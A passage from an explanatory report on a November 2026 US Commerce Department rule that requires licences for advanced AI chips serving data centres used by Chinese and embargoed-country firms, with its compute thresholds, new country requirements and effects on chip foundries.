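The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with such rentals. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export office, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing limits through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a total score of more than 12 million to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share their work over a network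 count as one. A Rubin GPU scores 140,000, so a rack of 72 stays under the limit and 86 GPUs exceed it. It would take 2,271 RTX 4090s to exceed the limit.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips exported to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many US-owned buyers. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government had said it wouldn't enforce. The older chip categories still determine which products the rule covers.

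The problem is hardest for chip factories, which receive a design and may not know what the customer will use it for. Unless the designer has US approval, a factory must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for AI data centres, and under the November rule it has fewer ways to prove otherwise.
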